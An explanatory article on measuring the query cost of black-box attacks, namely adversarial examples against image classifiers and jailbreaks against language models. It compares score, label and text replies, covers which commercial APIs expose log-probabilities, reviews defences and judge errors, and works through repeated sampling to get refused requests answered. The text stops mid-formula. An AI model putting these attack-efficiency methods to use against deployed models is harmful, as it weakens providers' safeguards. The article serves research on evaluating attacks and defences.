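# What should count as one query when comparing the cost of attacks on AI models

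## What is a query, and why are two queries not always equal?

Many machine-learning models run on a company's computers, and users send them inputs and receive replies over a network. Users never see the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. An attacker in the same position has only the replies to work with. Researchers usually state the cost of such an attack as the number of queries it needs, where a query is one input sent to the target model together with the model's reply.

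Two attacks serve as running examples. The first targets an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker wants it to misclassify a picture that a person would still read correctly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as finding an image that differs from the original by less than a given small bound at every pixel and that the classifier assigns to a given wrong class. Such an image is called an adversarial example. The second attack, called a jailbreak, targets a language model trained to refuse certain requests. The attacker looks for a wording that gets an answer anyway.

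Both tasks are much easier with the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel at once how much a small change would raise the probability of the wrong class. The attacker can then use the gradient to change the image without any help from the model's owner. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals and must find useful changes by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. An attack can be black-box even when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) mention models that run there inside an encrypted enclave, where the attacker can query them without limit but can't read their parameters.

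"Black-box" therefore covers very different situations, and a query count means little without a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker may query the target before sending the final input, how much each reply reveals, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Query counts describe attackers who can query the target repeatedly and adjust their input after seeing each reply. Someone who writes malware to slip past a victim's filter, but cannot test it against that filter, makes no preparatory queries. That attacker can only practise on a surrogate model, run locally in place of the target, and hope that the result carries over.

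### Four kinds of reply

What such an attacker may send and what the model returns together make up the interface. In formal terms a query is a call to an oracle, a function that the attacker can evaluate but cannot inspect. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write a classifier as a function $M$ that maps an input $x$ to a list of $K$ probabilities, one per class, which add up to one. It helps to add a second function, $r$, for whatever the interface does to that list before the attacker sees anything:

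$$O(x) = r(M(x)).$$

If $r$ returns the list unchanged, the reply gives full scores. If $r$ keeps only the $k$ largest entries with their classes, the reply gives top-k scores. If $r$ keeps only the name of the highest-scoring class, the reply is a hard label.

A language model does something similar one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The process then repeats with that token added. The returned text consists of the picked tokens. The same input can therefore produce different texts on different runs, whereas a classifier without added noise gives the same output each time.

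The table shows the four replies for one photograph and for one request that a language model should refuse. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of reply | A photograph of a cat | A request the model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | tabby 0.61, tiger cat 0.24, lynx 0.06, and a number for each of the other 997 classes | "I" 0.83, "Sorry" 0.11, and so on through the vocabulary, including "Sure" at 0.0004 |
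| Top-k scores (k = 2) | tabby 0.61, tiger cat 0.24 | "I" 0.83, "Sorry" 0.11 |
| Hard label | tabby | flagged |
| Generated text | "A striped cat asleep on a windowsill." | "I can't help with that." |

For the request, the scores are for the first token of the answer, the label comes from a safety filter that checks the input, and the text is the whole answer. For the photograph, the text would come from a model that accepts images and writes about them.

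Suppose the attacker alters the photograph very slightly, and the probability of "tabby" drops from 0.61 to 0.60. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "tabby" again and cannot tell whether it did. The same is true of the language model. If a new wording raises the probability of "Sure" tenfold, from 0.0004 to 0.004, only an attacker who sees the full scores can detect the progress, because the top two tokens are the same as before and the text is very probably another refusal.

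Real interfaces do not always fit one row. A reply with the winning class and its probability is a top-k reply with k equal to one, and it gives the attacker considerably more information than the class alone. Ilyas and colleagues use "label-only" for a ranked list of several labels without scores, which gives some information about near misses that a single label does not. They also found that the scores from Google's image service did not add up to one and that the number of classes returned varied between queries. An attacker can still track whether such a score rises or falls, but cannot read it as a probability.

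### What an attacker learns and what an attacker pays

Two queries can differ in what the attacker learns from the reply and in what the attacker gives up to get it. These differences have separate causes, and the number of queries alone doesn't measure either one.

The standard way to attack a classifier with scores shows the learning side. Let $f(x)$ be the gap between the largest and the second-largest probability, which the attacker wants to close. The attacker cannot compute the gradient of $f$ but can estimate it by nudging the image in $m$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each time by a small step $\mu$, and watching what happens to the gap. Javeri and colleagues give the estimate as

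$$\hat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i .$$

Each direction is weighted by how much it changed the gap, and every query contributes something to the sum. With hard labels, the attacker cannot compute $f$, and most small steps leave the label unchanged, so most queries near the original image contribute nothing. Label-only attacks have to search for where the label flips, which typically takes more queries.

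Replies of the same kind can also differ in value. The defence that Javeri and colleagues propose returns a complete but altered list of probabilities. It keeps the winning class in place and limits the total change to the list, but within that limit it sets the numbers so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one. An honest user loses little, while an attacker who feeds the numbers into the formula above gets a misleading direction. Two services could therefore both advertise full scores, yet a query to one could be much less useful to an attacker than a query to the other.

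A query's price does not always reflect how useful the reply is to the attacker. A classifier computes its whole list of probabilities whether the interface returns the list or only the most likely class, so the two replies can cost the provider the same to produce and the attacker the same to buy, even though the second is far less useful. With language models, the price varies even when the kind of reply stays the same. A one-line prompt that gets a one-line refusal counts as one query, and so does a hundred-page prompt that gets a long answer, though the longer exchange costs more. Each query also takes time and may attract the provider's attention.

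Researchers nevertheless settled on counting queries, for practical reasons. The provider and the attacker can both observe the count from outside the model, without agreeing on how the attack works, and providers limit it. Ilyas and colleagues treat a cap on queries as a stand-in for other limits, such as a deadline when the model answers slowly or a budget when each answer costs money. They give the example of Clarifai's service for detecting indecent images, which charged at least 2.40 dollars per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about 2,400 dollars. Suya and colleagues add that attackers also want to limit queries to avoid suspicion. Researchers have since used the count to assess defences too, and Javeri and colleagues present theirs as a way to push an attack past its query budget.

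Papers differ in what they count as one query. In their theoretical analysis, Javeri and colleagues count each step of the attack as one query, although the estimate above needs the model's output at $m + 1$ points per step. Ilyas and colleagues count steps and queries separately. With a limit of $L$ queries and $N$ queries per gradient estimate, their attacker gets $L/N$ steps. A reader who mistook steps for queries would underestimate the number of queries by a large factor.

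### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

Much of the research on query counts assumes that the attacker sees scores, but the main commercial language models now mostly return text. Any scores they offer are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a more likely token has a value closer to zero.

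OpenAI still offers log-probabilities for some models. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reply contains either text or a refusal. Developers can request a top-k reply, which gives the log-probability of each token in the text and of up to 20 top alternatives per position. A refusal has its own type in the data format, so when the interface uses that type, an attacker's program can read a hard label without interpreting any words. However, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return text without scores.

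Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. For every Claude model reached this way, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities without an error message and always leaves that field of the reply empty. The documentation mentions several features that only Anthropic's native interface has, such as summaries of the model's reasoning, but log-probabilities are not among them. Attackers also have little control over the randomness of the text. According to the same documentation, trying to lower the temperature, which would make output more predictable, returns an error on Claude 4.7 and later models.

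Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform, then stopped offering them on newer ones within about a year. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced the feature in July 2025, and Google Cloud documents one field that turns it on and another that sets how many alternatives to return for each token. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a question on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. Reports conflict on the older 2.5 generation. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that they had stopped on 2.5 as well.

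The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reported that Google has also switched to a newer interface, with the old one still running. A developer moving software to the newer one wrote in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that it seems to lack the fields for log-probabilities. The answer J_Kvt received covers only the 3.X models, so it does not show what later generations return.

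The evidence for image services is older, and providers may have since changed what they return. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described three services that returned different amounts of information. Clarifai's detector returned a probability for its single yes-or-no question, which amounts to full scores. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for up to ten of several thousand classes. Google Photos labeled a user's pictures but gave no scores.

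Because of these changes, an old query count may no longer hold, since it was measured on a model behind a particular interface on a particular date. Users in the second Gemini thread found that a request that had worked the day before now failed under the same model names. An attack that relied on those scores would have stopped working overnight, even if the weights had not changed.

Suya and colleagues found published papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had to work with less access to the model. When they gave the older attacks the same access, the claimed advantage often disappeared. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models. Suppose an attack on one classifier succeeds after 300 queries that return full scores, and an attack on another succeeds after 3,000 queries that return only labels. This tenfold difference doesn't show which model is more robust,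 because nobody has attacked the first using labels alone, which might have taken 1,000 queries or 100,000.

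## How much more is a score worth than a label?

Comparing attacks that receive different kinds of reply requires an exchange rate, which is the number of queries through one interface that achieve as much as one query through another, for a stated goal and attack. Between labels and full scores, this rate can be below two or above two hundred, and much of that spread comes from differences in the attack and its goal.

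### From labels to numbers

For the same photograph of the cat, the classifier gives "tabby" 0.61 and "tiger cat" 0.24, a gap of 0.37. The attacker moves the picture a distance of 0.01 in some direction, queries again, and finds a gap of 0.36. Dividing the change by the distance gives a slope of −1, so the attacker has learned from two queries both that this direction helps and how much. Each further direction takes one more query, because the first reply serves as the baseline for all of them. Ilyas and colleagues use two queries per direction, one on either side of the current picture, which cancels part of the error that curvature causes.

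Covering every direction would take far too many queries. The attacked classifier takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, so a complete gradient would need 536,406 queries, one on either side of each number's value. The attack instead makes a rough estimate from 50 queries, takes a small step, and estimates again.

If the classifier returns only a label, it returns "tabby" for both pictures. The attacker learns only which side of the decision boundary each picture is on. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

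Labels can still produce numbers. Suppose the attacker moves away from the original picture in a fixed direction and knows that the label changes once, somewhere between distance 0 and distance 1. A query at 0.5 shows which half contains the boundary, a query at the middle of that half shows which quarter, and so on. After $n$ queries the remaining interval has length $2^{-n}$. For a tolerance of 0.001 the attacker needs

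$$2^{-n} \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \log_2 1000 \approx 9.97,$$

which means ten queries. One real number therefore costs about ten labels, and each further decimal digit costs about 3.3 more.

Estimating a slope in this distance takes two distances, or about twenty labels, which is ten times the two queries used by the attacker with scores. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that finds the sign of the slope, though not its size, from a single label once the attacker knows the distance to the boundary in one direction. The attacker tilts the direction slightly and queries once at the same distance. If the label is still "tabby", the boundary is farther away in the new direction, and if the label has changed, the boundary is closer.

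Losing the size costs less than one might expect. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient, so that 1 means a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. For an image of $d$ numbers and signs in $q$ random perpendicular directions, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right).$$

Exact slopes in the same $q$ directions would give an average of $q/d$, because each direction accounts for an average of $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length. For 100 directions, signs give about $64/d$ and exact slopes give $100/d$, so it takes about 157 signs to match 100 exact slopes. Adding ten queries to locate the boundary brings the total to 167 labels against 101 score queries, or about 1.7 labels per score query. Measuring all 101 distances by binary search would have taken 1,010 labels, or ten per score query.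 The attacker receives the same kind of reply in both cases, so the difference between the two rates comes from the attacker's method.

This calculation covers a single gradient estimate and assumes that ten queries locate the boundary precisely enough for the signs to be right. Over a whole attack the gap is usually wider. An attacker with scores can start from the original picture and see progress from the first query. A label-only attacker usually starts from a picture that already gets the wrong label, often one quite different from the original, and has to make it resemble the original while keeping that label. Each new distance they need requires another binary search.

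### The comparison of 2018

Ilyas and colleagues made an early direct comparison of scores and labels. They attacked a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and varied which parts of its output the attack received. For each test image they picked a wrong class at random, and the attack had to make the classifier choose that class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 1,000 images for each of the two settings with scores and 100 for the setting with labels alone.

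| Reply | Success rate | Median queries | Relative to full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| Top class with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 | about 234 |

Much of the last jump comes from how the label-only attack replaces the missing score. It queries 50 copies of the picture, each with slight random noise, and checks how often the classifier still chooses the target class. It then uses that frequency as a score and proceeds like the attack that sees the top score. Each gradient estimate needs 50 such values, so it requires 2,500 queries instead of 50. The median query counts for the two attacks differ by a factor of 54, close to the factor of 50 from the noisy copies. If the researchers had used 20 noisy copies, the measured ratio might have been much lower, provided the attack still worked.

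Repeated sampling also takes many queries to turn labels into a number. A share estimated from 50 yes-or-no replies has a typical error of up to 0.07, and reducing that error to 0.001 would take up to 250,000 replies. Binary search finds a distance to the same tolerance with ten replies. The share and the distance measure different things, but the difference in the number of queries helps explain why many later label-only attacks work with distances.

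The results are now mainly of historical interest, because both kinds of attack have improved. Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, write that strong score attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks require thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) puts the label-only figure at up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, a pattern that a provider may notice. Both statements summarise many attacks with different goals, so at best they support an order-of-magnitude estimate that one score is worth roughly a hundred or more labels.

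Recent papers on new attacks don't settle how much more a score is worth than a label, because they mostly compare attacks that receive the same kind of reply. Ma and colleagues test their method against 11 other label-only attacks, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests its method against 13. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares a new score attack with three older ones. These tests show which attack makes the best use of a given kind of reply, but they don't repeat the 2018 comparison using current methods on one model.

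The attack's goal also affects the number of queries. The 2018 attacks had to make the model choose one particular wrong class, which is much harder than making it choose any wrong class. Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack with the easier goal. This score attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It succeeded on 99.47% of images against an undefended ImageNet classifier, with an average of 134 queries per success. The 2.7 million queries of 2018 are about 20,000 times as many, but most of that difference comes from the easier goal and the newer attack.

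For some images, the reply makes no difference. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's first query, which adds random noise before any reply arrives, fooled a standard classifier on about 35% of images when any wrong class counted as a success. An attacker who sees only labels could send the same first query and succeed just as often. An average over all images mixes these cases with images on which the scores save thousands of queries.

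### When an attack with more information does worse

Top-k scores fall between full scores and bare labels, and their value also depends on the attacker's goal. If any wrong class will do, the attacker mainly needs to track whether the correct class's score is falling. Even a top-1 reply contains that score, because the correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. Suya and colleagues note that most full-score attacks therefore work with top-k replies without modification. If the attacker wants one particular class out of 1,000, that class is probably missing from the list at the start, so the attacker has to begin with a picture of the target class and make it more like the original without letting the class drop out of the list.

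Their survey found only one published attack designed for top-k replies, a 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues, although commercial services often return such replies. They built a second by adapting Square Attack. They had to replace the rule that the 2018 attack uses to decide when to shrink the change to the picture, because it made Square Attack worse. They then tested both attacks with a particular target class, a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top score visible. The new attack clearly outperformed the old one as the number of queries grew. However, SignFlip, an existing attack that uses only labels, outperformed the new attack over most of the query range.

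Read literally, this result would mean that the top score is worth less than nothing. That cannot be right, because an attacker can always discard information. Let $N_{\text{full}}$, $N_{\text{top-}k}$ and $N_{\text{label}}$ be the smallest numbers of queries with which any possible attack could reach a given success rate on the same model with the same goal. Anyone who receives full scores can cut the list down to its top entries, and anyone who receives top-k scores can keep only the name of the winning class. Every label-only attack therefore also works through the richer interfaces, with the same number of queries, and so

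$$N_{\text{full}} \le N_{\text{top-}k} \le N_{\text{label}}.$$

The argument ranks the three numbers but doesn't show how far apart they are, and they could be equal or differ by a factor of a thousand. It also holds only if the richer reply contains all the information in the poorer one, which isn't the case if a service returns scores for one version of a model and labels for another. Where the argument holds, an attack that uses the richer reply but does worse in tests than one that uses the poorer reply is likely to be a weak attack. Suya and colleagues conclude that researchers who propose an attack should also test it against attacks that use only part of the same information.

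A measured exchange rate can be inaccurate even when it has the expected order. A published query count is only an upper limit on the number of queries needed, because a better attack might use fewer. Dividing one upper limit by another can therefore overstate the value of scores if the label-only attack is inefficient, or understate it if the score attack is inefficient.

An attack by Reza and colleagues shows how much such a figure can change. It uses full scores but follows a search path taken from a label-only attack, a semicircle near the decision boundary. Against a standard ImageNet classifier, with a particular target class and a fairly generous limit on the total change to the picture, Square Attack, which also uses scores, succeeded on 70.4% of images within 30,000 queries. The new attack succeeded on 71.6% within 10,000. At that success rate, replacing Square Attack with the new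 attack would triple the measured value of a score relative to a label, even though the model and its interface stayed the same.

Improvements in label-only attacks move the rate in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues adapted a method for speeding up gradient-based searches to work with labels. The method uses the direction of earlier steps to choose where to take the next estimate. One of the colleagues, Shuyu Cheng, had applied it to score attacks with other researchers in 2021. The label version outperformed all 13 label-only attacks in their tests. Ideas move between the two fields in both directions, often with a delay of some years, so a rate measured during that delay partly reflects which field is ahead.

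In their survey, Suya and colleagues also report that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time and attacks with full scores succeed nearly 100% of the time. We can't calculate from these figures how many label queries one score query is worth, because the attacks reach different levels of success. We would also need the number of label queries needed to reach nearly 100%, or the number of score queries needed to reach 20%.

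### Scores from a real service

All these figures come from laboratory tests, in which the attack usually changes the model's numerical input directly. Users of a commercial service instead send an image file, which the service decodes and resizes first. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) examined how much this matters by running three score attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, both on local models and through cloud interfaces, with a limit of 1,000 queries per picture.

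Square Attack and Bandits Attack, which estimates gradients, succeeded significantly less often through the cloud interfaces. SimBA, a simple baseline that tries one direction after another, succeeded on only about 5% of pictures in either setting, so its success rate had little room to fall.

Wu and colleagues trace the difference to steps that laboratory tests leave out. Services commonly accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression can remove part of a small change before the picture reaches the model. Services also resize pictures. An attack on a local model typically alters a picture that is already the model's input size, while an outside attacker has to alter a larger picture without knowing that size. A common way of shrinking pictures reads only some of the original pixels. When it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it reads at most four of every sixteen. Changing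 an unread pixel has no effect on the scores, so the slope there is zero and a query that tests it is wasted. Some attacks also gained an unfair advantage by sending pixel values that no image file can contain, which local software accepts and cloud services reject.

Published query counts for score attacks are therefore probably too low for real services. It is less clear whether the number of label queries that one score query is worth also changes, because compression and resizing affect label-only attacks too, and Wu and colleagues tested only attacks that use scores. They also built DeepAPI, an open-source service that puts standard classifiers behind a realistic interface and can return probabilities, the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 predictions, or labels alone. Researchers could use it to answer the question by attacking one model through several kinds of reply, processing the images the same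 way each time.

Slow replies also limit how many queries an attacker can practically send. Wu and colleagues give a typical response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds per query, whereas a local model can answer more than 100 queries per second. At 0.5 to 2 seconds each, a thousand queries sent one after another would take 8 to 33 minutes. Ilyas and colleagues did make Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog in 2018, but they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their laboratory tests.

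### Rounded and disturbed scores

A provider can also deliberately make scores less useful, most simply by rounding them. If the service rounds to two decimals, each score can be wrong by up to 0.005 and the difference between two scores by up to 0.01. The attacker estimates the slope by dividing that difference by the length of the step. With a step of 0.001, which Ilyas and colleagues used, the estimate could be wrong by up to 10, while the true slope in the cat example was −1. A longer step reduces the rounding error, but the estimate then describes the slope at the current picture less accurately.

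The more coarsely a score is rounded, the less it reveals beyond the label. With one decimal, 0.61 and 0.60 both appear as 0.6. For a yes-or-no question, rounding the probability to a whole number leaves only the label. Moderately rounded scores are still more useful than labels because the reply also changes at inputs far from the decision boundary. With two decimals, for instance, it changes where the probability passes 0.605. The attacker can find such a point by binary search, just as a label-only attacker finds the boundary.

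If the service instead adds random noise that is independent from one query to the next, the attacker can repeat a query and average the replies. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred noisy scores are worth about as much to that attacker as one score with a tenth of the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes a variant in which the service multiplies the raw outputs behind the probabilities by a random positive factor. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme from query to query but keeps the classes in the same order.

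The gradient-confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues alters scores without randomness, so the same picture always gets the same scores and averaging doesn't help. They compared it with other defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a limit of 1,000 queries per picture. The table gives their results for one version of Square Attack. The last column also counts queries from failed attacks, assuming each used all 1,000.

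| Defence | Success rate | Average queries per successful attack | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.76% | 466 | about 610 |
| Random noise on the input | 24.92% | 290 | about 3,300 |
| Random noise on the output | 20.98% | 188 | about 4,000 |
| Random logit scaling | 12.76% | 269 | about 7,100 |
| AAA, which reshapes the scores so that progress looks like a setback | 9.77% | 175 | about 9,400 |
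| Gradient confusion | 4.15% | 21 | about 23,100 |

Under gradient confusion, the attack fails on almost every picture, and the few successes come from pictures that need hardly any queries. This is why the average number of queries per successful attack falls from 466 to 21, even though the model has become harder to attack. Counting the queries spent on failed attacks, each success takes about 38 times as many queries as without a defence. For this attack and budget, a disturbed score query is therefore worth about one thirty-eighth of an ordinary one. The figure varies with the attack. Against another version of Square Attack, which limits the change to each pixel, the defence reduced the success rate only from 99.38% to 30.71%.

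It is less clear why the effect is so strong. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the directions implied by the altered scores and by the original scores. It averaged 25 to 28 degrees on ten pictures over 100 steps of the attack. According to their theorem on random search, an angle of $\theta$ gives the attacker a probability of about $\theta/\pi$ of misjudging whether a very small step helped, which is 14 to 16% here. Most of the attacker's judgements would therefore still be right, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. Javeri and colleagues argue that the errors accumulate over many steps. Square Attack also changes whole patches at once, so a theorem about very small steps may not describe it well.

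This protection has drawbacks for other users. On ImageNet, the defence changed the class scores by a total of 0.58 on average, which means it shifted 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others. That is more than under any of the four other defences with a reported figure. Anyone who uses the scores to judge the model's confidence would notice such a shift. The defence also makes each reply take about 15% longer.

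An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. Javeri and colleagues tested two such attacks on an ImageNet classifier, one that averages ten replies and one that reverses direction when progress stalls. The more successful attack against each defence worked on 30.12% of pictures under gradient confusion, 36.19% under random logit scaling and 40.53% under AAA. Gradient confusion's advantage over the other defences is much smaller against these attacks than in the table.

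Both of these attacks use the scores. Gradient confusion always keeps the winning class, so a label-only attacker gets the same replies as before and needs no extra queries. Since an attacker who sees scores can discard everything but the label, the fewest queries needed to attack the defended model cannot exceed $N_{\text{label}}$ for the undefended one. At most, such a defence reduces the value of a score query to that of a label query. The tests stop at 1,000 queries, while label-only attacks often need several thousand, so a low success rate within that limit doesn't show how well the model would resist a label-only attacker who kept going.

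## What is a generated text worth to an attacker?

A language model that returns only text gives the attacker no score to follow, but the text usually reveals more than a label would. How much more depends on how the attacker reads it. A program can check whether the model refused. A judge, which may be another model or a person, can grade how close the reply comes to the attacker's goal. An attacker can also use the reply's wording to decide what to change in the next prompt. The reply counts as one query in all three cases, but how much it helps the attacker and the resources needed to use it differ.

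### Refused or complied

The method that takes the least compute, almost none, is to search the reply for phrases such as "I can't help". But Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can avoid every listed phrase and still be useless. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give an example in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, where a model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the danger, and phrase matching counted the warning as a successful jailbreak.

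Such errors can account for most of the reported successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, sent them to three open models and translated the replies back into English. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, while a Qwen3 model that graded the content counted 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they selected for one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. An attacker who stopped when phrase matching reported success would have had almost nothing useful.

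OpenAI's separate type for refusals makes the refusal label more reliable, but it doesn't show whether an unmarked reply is any use.

### The price of a judge

Grading a reply takes at least one more model call, but it lets the attacker see partial progress. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding an attacking model during training. The attack succeeded on 88% of goals against Qwen3-8B when the reward was a grade from 0 to 10 from GPT-4, and on 82% when only complete success was rewarded. The gain is modest and was measured on one small model.

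More careful judging takes more calls. In the method that Davis and colleagues propose, one call reads the reply alone and reconstructs the request it answers. A second call writes five similar requests that ask for something else, and five more calls each check whether the reconstruction matches the original request better than one of these does. A full judgement takes seven calls, though one is enough if the reply contains nothing to reconstruct. None of these calls go to the target, so they don't appear in its query count.

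Judges also differ in which replies they count as successes. *JailMeter* (2026) tests several judges on the same set of replies, which excludes outright refusals. StrongREJECT, a rubric that scores whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is, identified only 25.7% of the real successes. JailbreakRadar identified 98.6%, but only 29.1% of the replies it counted as successes were real ones, little better than the roughly 22% it would have got by counting every reply as a success.

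Mu later tested StrongREJECT on the same set and reported an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, of 85.0%. To reach that score, the judge must have recognised at least 74% of the successes. The difference between the two tests probably comes from the model that applied the rubric or from the cut-off score. Davis and colleagues found that replacing one small judge model with another raised the reported success rate of one attack from 6% to 88%. The judge also guided the attack in each run, so part of that increase reflects a real difference in what the attack achieved.

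As *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out, a judge's errors can affect both the attack's next step and the final success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the effect on the success rate. If a share $\alpha$ of replies are real successes, the judge will on average report

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

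where TPR is the share of real successes it recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts. The judge in *ATTCK-R* recognised 104 of 122 violations, or 85%, and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies, or 9.6%. If only 1% of replies complied and the error rates stayed the same, this judge would report a success rate of about 10%, and eleven out of twelve reported successes would be false. The error rates would probably be lower in practice, because most of the failures would be plain refusals, which are easier to recognise.

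If an attack stops only when the judge reports a success, each success the judge misses leads the attacker to send extra queries. With a judge that recognises 25.7% of successes, the attacker would obtain about four real successes on average before stopping, and so would need about four times as many queries as with a perfect judge. False alarms stop the attack too early. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 replies each, even if every reply were a failure.

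### What the wording adds

A refusal that names the objectionable part of a request gives the attacker information about every other prompt containing that part, whereas a grade of 2 out of 10 describes only the prompt just sent. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) develops a general theory of this advantage, without reference to attacks. The theory measures how much feedback in words narrows down the unknown reward. When one piece of feedback rules out many possibilities, a learner can need fewer attempts than one who sees only the reward. A stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" rules out very little, so its wording adds hardly any information beyond the label.

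Generated text seems to be moderately useful in actual attacks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) broke five multi-turn attacks into their components and gave them equal limits on turns and retries. Most of the variation in success came from the method of writing prompts. Revising a failed prompt based on the reply helped less, and repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could work about as well as methods that kept generating new strategies.

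The wording of a reply also affects its grade, even when the meaning stays the same. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a defence. The provider rewrites each reply so that it keeps its meaning but looks more harmful to the attacker's judge. The attacker then mistakes a harmless reply for progress and builds on the wrong prompt. This reduced the success of all seven attacks tested against GPT-4o, and for one of them, rewriting only the first reply was enough to reduce success. The defence misleads attackers who rely on text in roughly the way gradient confusion misleads those who rely on scores. A person reading the replies would probably be harder to mislead than a judge model.

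### Why an attacker sends the same prompt twice

Repeating a prompt isn't redundant, because each reply from a language model is normally a fresh random draw. If a prompt has a fixed chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one such answer in $K$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives 60% after 90 replies and 98% after 392.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero by all three of their judging methods. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. It was about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase reflects real compliance.

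Comparisons of attacks can be badly misleading if they ignore how many times each request was tried. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single reply. They also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, repeating each one 50 times at a high temperature, and got at least one reply that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge.

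Two models can have the same average chance of complying per reply but differ in how much an attacker gains by repeating requests. Suppose one model complies 1% of the time with every request, while another always complies with 1% of requests and never with the rest. If each request is sent once, both models comply 1% of the time on average. After 100 replies per request, the first has complied at least once with about 63% of the requests, and the second still with only 1%.

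Repetition also has diminishing returns. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most repeated replies from a safety-trained model are near-identical refusals. A hundred refusals in a row make a compliance rate of 3% or more unlikely ($0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05), but they give the attacker no hint of what to change.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose one prompt gets compliance 1% of the time and a revised version 2% of the time. To detect the improvement from text alone, the attacker has to sample both prompts and count. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. The number of replies needed for each prompt is then approximately

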